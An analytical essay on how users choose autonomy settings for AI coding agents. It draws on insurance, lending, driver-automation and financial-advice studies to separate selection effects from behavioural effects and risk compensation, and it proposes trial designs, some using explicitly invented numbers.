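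Finkelstein and McGarry found offsetting effects of this kind in nursing-home insurance. They suggest looking for a trait that the insurer ignores but that predicts both coverage and claims. For agents, the trait could be a user's score on a test of spotting dangerous commands, taken before the user chooses a mode so that the mode can't affect the score. Low scorers might have more failures only because they choose autonomy and autonomy causes failures, so the analyst should check that the score also predicts failures among users on the same mode.

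An analyst also has to decide what to control for. Car insurers already set prices by the driver's age and car, so the test for adverse selection in insurance controls for both. An agent's developer usually gives careful and careless users the same price and the same default. If novices grant more autonomy and let more failures through, the developer needs to know, and controlling for experience would hide that pattern.

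### Randomizing the offer and then the mode

If borrowers on high interest rates default more often, the rates may attract riskier people or give the same people less reason to repay. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, found a way to measure these two effects separately, working with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year.

In 2003 the lender mailed loan offers to 57,533 former clients, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these clients, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. 41% of the borrowers learned only then that their actual rate would be lower than the one in the letter. A random 47% also learned that they would keep their rate on further loans for a year if they repaid on time.

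Borrowers who responded to different offers but received the same terms had the same reasons to repay, so any difference in default came from who they were. The terms explained any difference in default among borrowers who responded to the same offer but received different terms, because those borrowers were alike on average.

The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13–21% of the average, which is strong evidence of a behavioural effect. The evidence for selection was weaker: people who had accepted offers at higher interest rates defaulted more on every measure, but never by a statistically significant amount. The lender may already have screened out many of the riskiest borrowers, because these were former clients with good repayment records.

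Karlan and Zinman suggest adapting the design to other markets, and it would suit a coding agent well. The developer invites a random sample of users to try a high-autonomy mode and tells them that a lottery will decide who gets it. Half of those who accept receive the mode, and the other half stay on manual approval, as do the users who decline. People who turn down a loan drop out of the lender's data, but people who decline a mode keep using the agent, so the developer can count their failures too. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

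| Response to the invitation | Mode received | Harmful events per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | Manual approval | 4 |
| Accepted | Manual approval | 6 |
| Accepted | High autonomy | 9 |

Without the lottery, an analyst would see only the 4 harmful events among decliners and the 9 among accepters using the mode, a gap of 5. The lottery makes it possible to split this gap into two effects. Accepters have 2 more harmful events than decliners when both groups use manual approval, which is the selection effect. The mode then adds 3 more, which is the behavioural effect.

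If 40% of users would choose the mode and all users run the same number of sessions, average harm is 6 when everyone gets their choice and 4.8 when the mode is withdrawn. An analyst who attributed the whole gap between users who would choose the mode and those who wouldn't to the mode itself would expect withdrawal to reduce average harm to 4.

Health economists have split a real gap this way. *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in Private Health Insurance* used claims data from a large firm whose employees chose between more and less generous plans. It attributed 53% of the extra spending in the most generous plan to moral hazard and the rest to adverse selection, according to the abstract quoted by PNHP, an American doctors' organization. Putting everyone in the least generous plan would raise its annual premium by $1,000. Similarly, withdrawing the high-autonomy mode would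 raise harm under manual approval from 4 to 4.8, because the accepters would join the decliners.

Both effects in the example could arise without carelessness. Accepters may do riskier work, which the developer could test by planting the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command in both groups' sessions. Users may also get more done in the high-autonomy mode. If a session in that mode contains one and a half times as many actions, 9 harmful events per 1,000 sessions is the same rate per action as 6 per 1,000 sessions without it. An increase of that size is plausible, since *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates a cumulative increase in code commits of 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

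The trial would need about 13,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6 and 9 per 1,000 sessions, and about 19,500 to detect the difference between 4 and 6. It would need more in practice because sessions from the same user tend to be similar.

Keeping people in the trial may be harder. Karlan and Zinman surprised borrowers only with good news, and no approved borrower backed out. Here, half of those who accept don't get what they asked for. The research group METR (2026) ran into this problem when it paid developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly ruled out AI for some tasks. Some developers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that it was probably missing data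 on the most active adopters of AI, and a trial of autonomy could lose its heavy delegators in the same way.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. A developer could also promise the losers of the lottery access to the mode afterwards. The developer should compare users by the mode the lottery gave them, even if they later switched, because otherwise users would be selecting their own mode again. People who join a lottery may still differ from those who would turn on the mode without one, since they have to accept that they might not get it.

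### Choosing autonomy in order to stop watching

The lottery measures the effect of the autonomous mode only on people who want it. The effect on people who decline it might be quite different, and that might be why they decline.

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on moral hazard in health insurance*, studied the equivalent in medical spending. In their model, a person spends

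*m* = λ + ω(1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of the bill that the patient pays. Without insurance *c* is 1 and the person spends λ. With full insurance *c* is 0 and the person spends ω more. Traditional adverse selection occurs when people with a high λ, who are sicker, choose more cover. Selection on moral hazard occurs when people with a high ω choose more cover because they expect to use more care once they have it.

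The data came from the aluminium company Alcoa, which introduced health plans with higher deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts paying). Unionized workers moved to the new plans only when their union's contract expired, so the timing probably had little to do with their health. The change reduced annual medical spending by about $590 per employee, including spending on family members.

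Einav and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict the effect of moving employees from a plan with no deductible to one with a $3,000 family deductible. If everyone moved, spending would fall by an average of about $350 per employee, though by less than $50 for half of them and by more than $1,000 for a tenth. If only the 10% keenest on the high-deductible plan moved, their spending would fall by about $130. The people who would have cut their spending most preferred to keep the generous plan. Expected changes in behaviour affected the choice of plan about as much as health did, and much more than risk aversion. The exact split depends on the model's assumptions, because the data covered few years and few plans.

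A user might likewise turn on auto-approve to leave the agent running overnight. This person may be as careful as anyone else when approving actions manually, so comparing users on manual approval would show no selection effect, even though the people who switched to auto-approve would be the ones who had planned to stop watching.

In the invented example, the mode adds 3 harmful events per 1,000 sessions among accepters. Suppose it would add only 1 among decliners, who would keep watching the agent. A trial that randomly assigned modes to all users, without asking what they wanted, would find an average increase of 1.8. That average would understate the added harm if a developer offered the mode as an option, since only accepters would use it, and overstate the added harm from moving decliners into it.

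The developer could learn how users who decline the invitation would react by offering a random subset of users free usage for accepting it, then holding the same lottery. If the reward raised acceptance from 40% to 60% and the average behavioural effect fell from 3 to 2.3, the effect on the additional users who accepted would be about 1. The developer could also ask everyone before the lottery whether they would leave the agent unattended. A larger effect among those who said yes would suggest that people choose autonomy intending to change their behaviour.

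### Following the same users or projects over time

Without random assignment, an analyst can compare a user's failures before and after the user changes the agent's level of autonomy. This controls for lasting differences between users, such as skill, but assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. That assumption often fails, because people grant more autonomy when a better model comes out or when they start a different kind of project. Failures can also cause the change. Someone who turns approval prompts back on after an unusually bad month would probably have had a better month anyway, so the prompts will look more protective than they are.

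*Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance* dealt with a similar problem by following French drivers from 1995 to 1997. Their past claims affected their premiums, and high-risk drivers seemed to respond by choosing less cover over time. The study found moral hazard, but the result depended crucially on how it modelled the link between claims and later choices.

A comparison group can account for changes that affect everyone, such as a new model. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first contribution from a coding agent with similar projects as controls. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. Warnings from automated code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. The method assumes that both groups would have changed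 in the same way without the agent. That assumption fails if a project adopts an agent because it is about to rewrite half its code.

The size of the effect can also depend on the adopter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) sorted projects by how developed their AI practices were. In the least developed group, complexity and warnings generally kept rising after a coding agent arrived, while in the others they rose at first and then eased. Better engineers may have run the more developed projects, so the practices may not explain the difference. Even the projects with the most elaborate practices had 31% more duplicated code, possibly because they used agents most heavily. Both studies concern adoption and code quality, so they can't show how autonomy affects harmful actions.

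### Using a change of default

A new default changes how much autonomy many users grant, even though they didn't ask for the change. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes how Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied one such change. After the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default, organizations that used Cursor merged 39% more code changes than expected from the trend among organizations that didn't. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly.

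This is weak evidence that the new default did no harm. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the comparison included 24 organizations that had access and 8 that didn't, so it could have missed a moderate increase in reversals. Reversals also leave out the mistakes developers don't notice.

Claude Code's new default in August 2026 could support a better study, because Anthropic changed individual and team plans before enterprise plans. In the invented example, 40% of users had already chosen high autonomy. If the new default moved another 40% into it, and average harm rose from 6 to 6.4 events per 1,000 sessions but did not change on enterprise plans, then high autonomy would have added 0.4/0.4 = 1 harmful event per 1,000 sessions among the users who moved.

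That calculation assumes that the default affected harm only by changing people's modes, and that harm on both kinds of plan would otherwise have followed the same trend. Users who had already chosen their own setting provide a check, because the new default did not apply to them. If their failures also jumped in August, something other than the default probably caused the increase.

The result would apply to people who accept a default, not to heavy delegators who had already chosen autonomy. Claude Code's new default also removed most prompts and added the automated check, so the result would combine the effects of both changes. Because of the check, harm could fall even if users stopped watching.

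### What current agent data can separate

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers isolates the effect of using an automated check instead of a human reviewer, because both judged the same dangerous commands. But the testers could not choose a mode, so the experiment doesn't address selection. It would also have isolated the effect of fatigue if every tester had answered the same number of prompts, with the dangerous one at a random position.

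The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% in Anthropic's flagged sessions can't be split into selection and behavioural effects. That would require data on users who asked for auto-approve but had to stay on manual approval, which none of these studies has. A developer could collect this data by launching a new mode with a waiting list, admitting people at random, and counting failures among those still waiting.

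## What driving and flying show about risk compensation and attention

Drivers and pilots have used safeguards and automation for decades, and researchers have measured how their behaviour changed. In many of these studies a regulator or an experimenter decided who got the technology, so the results mostly reflect changes in behaviour rather than differences in who chose to use it.

### Do safer cars make drivers more reckless?

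In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks when such rules make accidents less harmful to them. He concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. According to a critique by Robertson (1977), Peltzman claimed that additional deaths among pedestrians and other non-occupants cancelled the gains for people inside cars.

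Peltzman relied on national trends, which have many causes, and other economists soon got different results. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but much less than the engineering gains. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no risk compensation.

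*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used a better source of variation, the different times at which American states passed seat-belt laws, starting in December 1984. This allowed it to compare changes in belt use and deaths across states from 1983 to 1997. The paper looked for risk compensation in the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a driver's seat belt can't protect them but puts them in more danger if it makes the driver careless.

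Cohen and Einav found no link between seat belt use and non-occupant deaths when they compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that laws had caused. Occupant deaths fell by about 0.13% for each 1% rise in belt use. The raw data had seemed to support Peltzman, because states with higher belt use had more non-occupant deaths, but people also buckle up more when the roads are dangerous.

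The estimate for non-occupants is imprecise, but it limits how much compensation the study could have missed. At the top of the margin of error, a 10% rise in belt use would kill about 100 more non-occupants a year while saving about 450 occupants, so the extra deaths would cancel roughly a fifth of the gain. However, in one version of the analysis, non-occupant deaths rose by about 9% in states where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. The rise vanished in another version, and Cohen and Einav could not explain it.

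Anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, improved safety less than seat belts did. The brakes had performed well on test tracks, and an analysis of past German crashes predicted that they would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%. In the experiment described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. Both groups crashed at about the same rate, though in different kinds of crashes. The researchers used later observations to identify six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

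Random assignment rules out selection here, but equal crash rates don't prove that changes in drivers' behaviour cancelled the brakes' whole benefit. The brakes may also have prevented fewer crashes on real roads than the engineers expected.

Motor racing gives cleaner data on behaviour because the cars are similar and the safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. A 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If a 10% improvement makes each crash 10% less likely to injure the driver, and crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra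 recklessness cancels about a fifth of the gain.

Formula One drivers seem to have offset the entire benefit of safety changes by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

### When safer technology leads to more dangerous use

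A simple model shows how the same kind of improvement can be offset completely in one setting and hardly at all in another. Take a user with files worth *k* who can delegate work worth *C* to an agent. The more the user delegates, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys both the files and the work. Let the chance of avoiding one be e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* measures how safe the agent is. The user's expected value is then

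(*C* + *k*) e^(−*C*/*S*)

which is highest when *C* = *S* − *k*, or when *C* is zero if the agent is too unsafe to use at all. The table shows what happens as the agent improves, for a user with files worth 1 who has at most 4 units of work to delegate.

| Safety of the agent (*S*) | Work delegated (*C*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 55% |
| 10 | 4 | 33% |
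| 40 | 4 | 10% |

When *S* rises from 2 to 5, the user delegates four times as much, and the chance of disaster rises to 55%. It would have fallen to 18% if the user had kept delegating the same amount. At *S* = 5 the user has delegated everything, so every further improvement makes the user safer. The percentages are far higher than most people would accept, but aviation has followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in them. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further improvements mostly made each flight safer.

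The abrupt limit in this example rules out partial compensation. If the benefit of delegating more declines gradually instead, the user's added risk-taking offsets only part of each improvement, as it did for NASCAR drivers.

Risk compensation is likely to be large when danger is what keeps people from doing something valuable. A racing driver, for example, can almost always gain by going slightly faster. Seat belts may have changed ordinary driving so little because commuters in traffic can't gain much by speeding up.

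An automated check should likewise have little effect on delegation by users who already delegate everything, but it could have a large effect on someone who has kept the agent away from a live database out of caution. So a new safeguard may increase autonomy most among users who had granted the least, and a study of only heavy delegators would miss this.

The model also assumes that users know how safe the agent is. If *S* is 2 but the user believes it is 4, the user delegates 3 units instead of 1, and the chance of disaster is 78% instead of 39%. A safeguard that sounds better than it is can therefore harm even someone who weighs the risks sensibly.

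### Supervising a car that partly drives itself

With seat belts and better brakes, the driver does all the driving. Adaptive cruise control takes over part of it by keeping to a chosen speed and slowing for the car ahead. Partial automation also steers to keep the car centred in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over, much as someone running an agent on auto-approve is supposed to watch for mistakes.

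One risk of adaptive cruise control is that drivers use it to go faster. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, lent cars to 40 drivers from the Boston area for about four weeks. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* reports that in free-flowing traffic, they were 95% likely to speed with adaptive cruise control on and 77% likely without it. According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), speeding drivers in 55 mph zones went a little over 1 mph faster with the system on. By a common formula, that raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The formula leaves out the system's benefits, such as keeping a longer distance from the car ahead, so the system could still make driving safer overall.

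More recent data show a similar pattern. Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, followed 24 drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs for a month each, over about 38,000 miles in total. With partial automation on, drivers sped for significantly longer and by slightly more. But they chose when to turn it on, so part of the difference may come from the trips on which they used it.

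Attention also declines as drivers get used to automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who were lent a Volvo with partial automation. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These volunteers hadn't bought the system, so careless people choosing it can't explain the change.

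A larger Volvo study followed 29 drivers in three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with partial automation on (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024). In two groups, distraction increased over the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning, so drivers don't always need a long period of building trust before they become distracted.

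The same report describes 14 people, all new to partial automation, who drove a Tesla for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention if it didn't detect their hands on the wheel, and they could clear the reminder by nudging the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated into stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder, so the drop in escalations didn't mean that they had become more attentive. They had learned to clear the reminders before they escalated, much as some agent users learn to click through permission prompts.

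Drivers in this study also differed a lot in ways the averages don't show. The car locked drivers out of the system 16 times for ignoring every warning, and 12 of those lockouts involved one person.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

So far there is little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. The claims data don't record whether the system was on, so low-speed accidents elsewhere could hide a small benefit on motorways.

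Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked at police-reported crashes instead. On motorway-type roads, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. But they had 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use partial automation. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because the cars with partial automation generally had better ones, and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark.

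An analyst can apply the same test to agents by checking whether people who often use auto-approve also have fewer failures than other users in sessions where it is off. If they do, the setting doesn't explain all of their lower failure rate.

Cicchino studied cars from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may work better. Removing the human supervisor has had better results, at least in one company's cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's system is designed to drive without a human, so this result doesn't mean that partial automation would be safer if drivers stopped watching.

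### Who buys these systems and who misuses them

There is little direct evidence on who buys partial automation. Cicchino's result on slow roads would fit advantageous selection, in which safer drivers buy the better-equipped cars, but the headlights could also explain the gap. Buyers may not have wanted the system, since carmakers often sell it as part of a package or as standard equipment. A proper test would compare buyers' crash records from before they bought the car.

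CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) describes a survey of regular users of partial automation systems from Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla, many of whom treated their cars as fully self-driving. About 40% of the Cadillac and Tesla users had been locked out of the system at some point for not paying attention, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. The head of IIHS concluded that early adopters still had a poor understanding of the technology's limits. This is a reason not to treat early adopters of AI agents as experts, but the survey covered only users, so it doesn't show that they were worse drivers than everyone else.

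The system's design may matter as much as the driver. Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver steers a little, while others switch off. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that, in a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose systems stay on were 40–48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. IIHS presents this in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) as evidence that small design differences can encourage safer habits. But the owners had chosen their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer cars that let them.

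### Why expertise doesn't prevent complacency

Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, much of which came from simulated flying. In a typical experiment, a participant steers an aircraft and manages its fuel while an automated system monitors the engine. The researchers make the automated system miss some faults and count how many the participant catches. People catch fewer when the system has been consistently reliable, especially when other tasks compete for their attention.

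Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly.

Looking less often at a reliable machine can be sensible, because a review isn't always worth the effort. Whether looking less leads to more harm depends on how much the machine improves. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 10 to 1 per 10,000 actions, and its user's detection rate drops from 80% to 20% as a result. Uncaught failures still fall from 2 to 0.8 per 10,000 actions, though they would have fallen to 0.2 if the user had stayed as attentive. If the failure rate had only halved and the detection rate had still dropped to 20%, uncaught failures would have doubled to 4.

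This weakens the argument that experts can safely be given more autonomy. For example, an expert who recognizes 80% of the harmful actions they read, but reads only a tenth of them, catches 8%, while a novice who recognizes 20% and reads half catches 10%. The advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed far more silent errors than beginners, but they worked on one short task at a time. Supervising several agents during a working day is closer to the conditions in which complacency appears.

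Experts may also use their skill to take on harder tasks. A chapter published by Science Serving Society calls driving "a self-paced task" because drivers choose how difficult to make it, and a more skilled driver may choose to make it harder. The Munich taxi drivers and the racing drivers were all professionals, and they still compensated. Similarly, a senior engineer might use an agent on a production system that a beginner would never work on.

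Expertise still helps, because an expert can write clearer instructions, isolate the agent from important data and repair damage faster, and not all of these advantages depend on constant attention. But a skill test taken under ideal conditions will overestimate how many failures an expert catches in daily use. A better test is to plant failures after weeks of uneventful work, while the expert is busy with something else.

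### How far the lessons carry over to agents

Drivers usually find out quickly when they have been careless, because they can see the car drift out of its lane and near misses frighten them. Agent users may not find out for months, so they get fewer reminders to be careful. Even drivers soon become less careful when nothing goes wrong. Building Speed recounts that when Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal.

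Slow feedback matters less when the damage can still be repaired. A driver may have a second or two to prevent a crash, but most of an agent's actions can be undone later. Complacency should therefore do the most damage through the small share of actions that are irreversible, and through mistakes that nobody notices until the backups have expired.

Training might teach a novice agent user to recognize a dangerous command, but the driving evidence gives little reason to expect that it would keep anyone watching for one. Drivers, unlike agent users, have to pass a test, yet the attention of the licensed volunteers in the IIHS studies still slipped within a month.

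A driver who stops paying attention risks injury or death, which should be a strong reason to keep watching. An agent's user more often risks files or money, sometimes an employer's, so attention could fall further. The harm can also shift to other people, as Peltzman argued it did to pedestrians. Good backups protect the user who keeps them, but if they encourage that user to give an agent more freedom on a shared server, colleagues bear the extra risk.

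No published experiment appears to have tested risk compensation directly among agent users. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes experiments on whether AI agents make people less vigilant about security and privacy, but doesn't yet report results. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers doesn't show whether a safeguard makes people take more risks.

A developer could run the missing test by turning on an automated check for everyone and telling only a random half of users about it. Both groups would have the same protection, so any difference in what they let their agents do would come from feeling safer. The developer could record whether the informed users gave agents access to live data more often, interrupted them less or backed up their data less often. It could then compare the size of the response between novices and experts, and between users who had granted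 agents a lot of autonomy before the trial and those who had granted little.

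## What retail finance shows about who delegates

The driving studies provide little evidence about who chooses to delegate, because someone other than the driver often made the choice. Bank and brokerage records are more useful because they show how much money a client has, how well the client invested before delegating, and what the client gained or lost afterwards.

### People who hire a financial adviser

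*Financial advisors* (Hackethal, Haliassos and Jappelli, 2012) used records from a German online broker and a German bank, and found that clients with advisers were richer and older than those without. At the broker they also had more investing experience, the opposite of what we would expect if people hired advisers because they knew little about investing. Clients over 60 were about ten percentage points more likely than those under 30 to use an adviser, a large difference at a broker where only 12.8% of clients did. This is advantageous selection, because the people who delegated had more money to absorb a loss and probably more skill to notice one.

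Yet clients with advisers did worse than those who invested alone. Between January 2003 and October 2005, advised accounts at the broker earned an average of 7.9% a year, compared with 12.9% for the rest. After controlling for clients' characteristics and location, Hackethal and colleagues found that using an adviser was associated with monthly returns about 0.4 percentage points lower. The advised accounts were less risky, but not by enough to justify the lower returns. At the bank, using an adviser was associated with lower returns and higher risk.

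Most of the independent advisers at the broker earned commissions on trades, and their clients' accounts had about twice the turnover of other accounts. Hackethal and colleagues compare advisers to babysitters, whom well-off parents pay to do a job the parents could do better themselves.

Experience only helps a client who checks the results, and neither firm calculated investment performance for its clients, so a busy client could lose several percentage points a year without noticing. Others may have noticed and decided that the time they saved was worth the money. We can't tell these clients apart from the records, but the records do give us reason not to assume that experienced people supervise well.

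Poor returns might also have led people to hire advisers. To check, Hackethal and colleagues used the size of the financial sector in each client's district to predict adviser use. They assumed that the sector's size had no direct effect on how well the client invested, and again found lower returns with an adviser. That assumption may be wrong, because people who live near many banks may also know more about investing.

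It is also possible that advisers sought out rich clients, rather than the other way round. An adviser on commission earns more from a large account, and many of the independent advisers had brought their clients from previous jobs at banks.

### Free advice that few people wanted

A brokerage can rule out that second explanation by offering advice to randomly chosen clients. In an experiment that began in 2009, a large German brokerage offered free advice to about 8,000 clients, first by email and then by phone. A computer program generated the recommendations, and the brokerage earned no commission on them. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 5% accepted, and that the investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to get it.

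*Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011), a summary of the same experiment, reports that clients who accepted the offer of advice were older, richer and more financially sophisticated than those who didn't. Clients with the worst past returns were less likely to accept. Since the brokerage had picked whom to contact at random, these differences came from the clients' own choices, not from advisers' preference for rich clients.

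But accepting advice isn't the same as delegating. Most clients who accepted the advice ignored the recommendations, and more than a third acted against them, buying securities the program hadn't recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. Following the advice in full would have meant replacing about 75% of the average portfolio, only slightly more than the 70% or so that the clients already replaced every year. These clients resemble people who install an AI agent and then approve almost nothing it proposes.

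Advantageous selection wasted much of the advice's potential benefit here, because the least sophisticated investors stood to gain the most but were less likely to follow it. Suppose following the advice would earn a weak investor $200 a year and a strong one $20. Ten strong investors who followed it would gain $200 a year in total, while ten weak ones would gain $2,000.

Adverse selection can therefore do some good when weak users would do badly on their own, even if they miss more of an agent's mistakes than stronger users do.

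### Handing the portfolio to software

Robo-advisers are programs that choose investments for a client. Some only make recommendations, while others run the whole portfolio.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a robo-adviser of the first kind, which an Indian brokerage launched in 2015. It calculated a better-balanced mix of shares, and the client could make all the necessary trades with one click, which is like approving a long list of an agent's actions at once.

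Clients who used the tool were about the same age as those who didn't, and equally likely to be men. But they had more money with the brokerage and traded more, averaging 186 trades compared with 122. They were also somewhat better at picking shares, so selection was again advantageous. Over the three months after a purchase, the shares that users bought trailed the market by 2.6%, compared with 3.6% for non-users.

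The people with the most room to improve again gained the most. D'Acunto and colleagues found that clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held after using the tool, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who had held more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees and earned no more than before. These are averages, and only about 38% of the least diversified clients held more stocks afterwards.

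Clients who use such a tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. The brokerage's human advisers phoned clients on certain days to promote the tool, so D'Acunto and colleagues compared clients who answered and used it with clients who missed the call. The least diversified clients still bought more shares, but the fall in volatility disappeared. This comparison still involves some selection, because it leaves out clients who answered but turned the tool down. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem.

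The tool didn't make its users complacent. They logged in on an average of about 11 days a month, up from 10. But they still had to approve the trades, and most used the tool only once, so they never had the long run of uneventful success that makes people less attentive.

Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, manages the whole portfolio and offers no human adviser to consult. In July 2015 it cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used this change to study who had been shut out by the higher minimum. Before the cut, half of American retail investors would have had to put in at least 30% of their wealth to join, according to UC San Diego's Rady School of Management, and 37% would have had to borrow.

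The share of customers from the second- and third-poorest fifths of Americans by wealth more than doubled, rising by 16 percentage points. The share from the poorest fifth did not change. Before the minimum deposit fell, most new customers from the second and third fifths had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum held others back. The bunching at $5,000 vanished as soon as the minimum fell.

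Lowering the minimum deposit made selection by wealth more adverse. People in the second-poorest fifth had only about $1,000 to $6,000, so they were far less able to absorb a loss than Wealthfront's earlier customers. But the lower minimum also let them risk less, since someone with $6,000 could now join by depositing 8% of it instead of 83%.

Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the cut made the new customers better off by the equivalent of 0.8% of lifetime consumption. The gain was 1.7% for those over 55 and 0.6% for those under 35, who would often have saved enough to meet the old minimum eventually. These estimates come from a model that compares Wealthfront's portfolios with the ones investors build for themselves, not from customers' actual returns. In the model, customers gain mainly from better diversification. That is plausible, but real customers could still end up worse off if the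 assets Wealthfront favours do badly for a decade.

Less skilled investors may also have been keener on this kind of service. Reher and Sun (2019), in *Automated Financial Management*, found that poorly diversified investors were more likely to open an automated account. In India, by contrast, the tool's users held more shares than other clients. This may be because the Indian tool helped people who already enjoyed picking shares, while an automated account appeals to people who would rather not.

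### Copying a stranger's trades

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, a user picks another investor, and the platform repeats that investor's trades with the user's money. The user hands over every decision except whom to copy and when to stop. Platforms rank investors by recent returns and usually pay those who attract copiers.

In *Copy trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020) tested in a laboratory whether this leads people to take too much risk. First, 176 students chose between four lotteries, to measure how much risk they were comfortable with. Each student then picked one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The safest asset never changed in price. The riskiest rose by 10% or fell by 3% in each of up to 40 periods, with a 4% chance each time of crashing to half its starting price. Anyone who held it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash.

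The students then chose again. One group of 80 repeated the task. A second group of 48 first saw a ranking of what the 80 had earned in their first round. A third group, also of 48, saw the same ranking and could press a button to copy someone in it, which meant receiving whatever that person earned in the second round.

| Group | Chose the riskiest asset, or copied someone who had |
|---|---|
| No information about others | 33% |
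| Saw the ranking | 48% |
| Saw the ranking and could copy | 65% |

Of the 48 people who could copy others, 17 did, and 12 of those copied the top earner. The top earner in such a ranking has usually taken a big risk and been lucky, so the ranking implicitly encourages risk-taking. The ranking alone had a clear effect, but the extra effect of the copy button is less certain, because with 48 people in each group, a gap between 48% and 65% could be due to chance.

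Students whose lottery choices were more risk-averse were more likely to copy. If that holds generally, the people least comfortable with losses are the most likely to hand their money to the investors who take the most risk. But the result comes from only 48 people and was only weakly significant in two of three analyses. The lotteries may also understate how much risk the students wanted. Their lottery choices implied that fewer than 2% would choose the riskiest asset, but 22% did so in the first round, before anyone had seen a ranking.

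The students who could copy others earned the most on average, but this was luck. Most copiers followed the top earner, who switched to a much safer asset in the second round and did well. A user who judged copy trading by that outcome would learn the wrong lesson, as might someone who concluded from a month without incidents that an agent needs no supervision.

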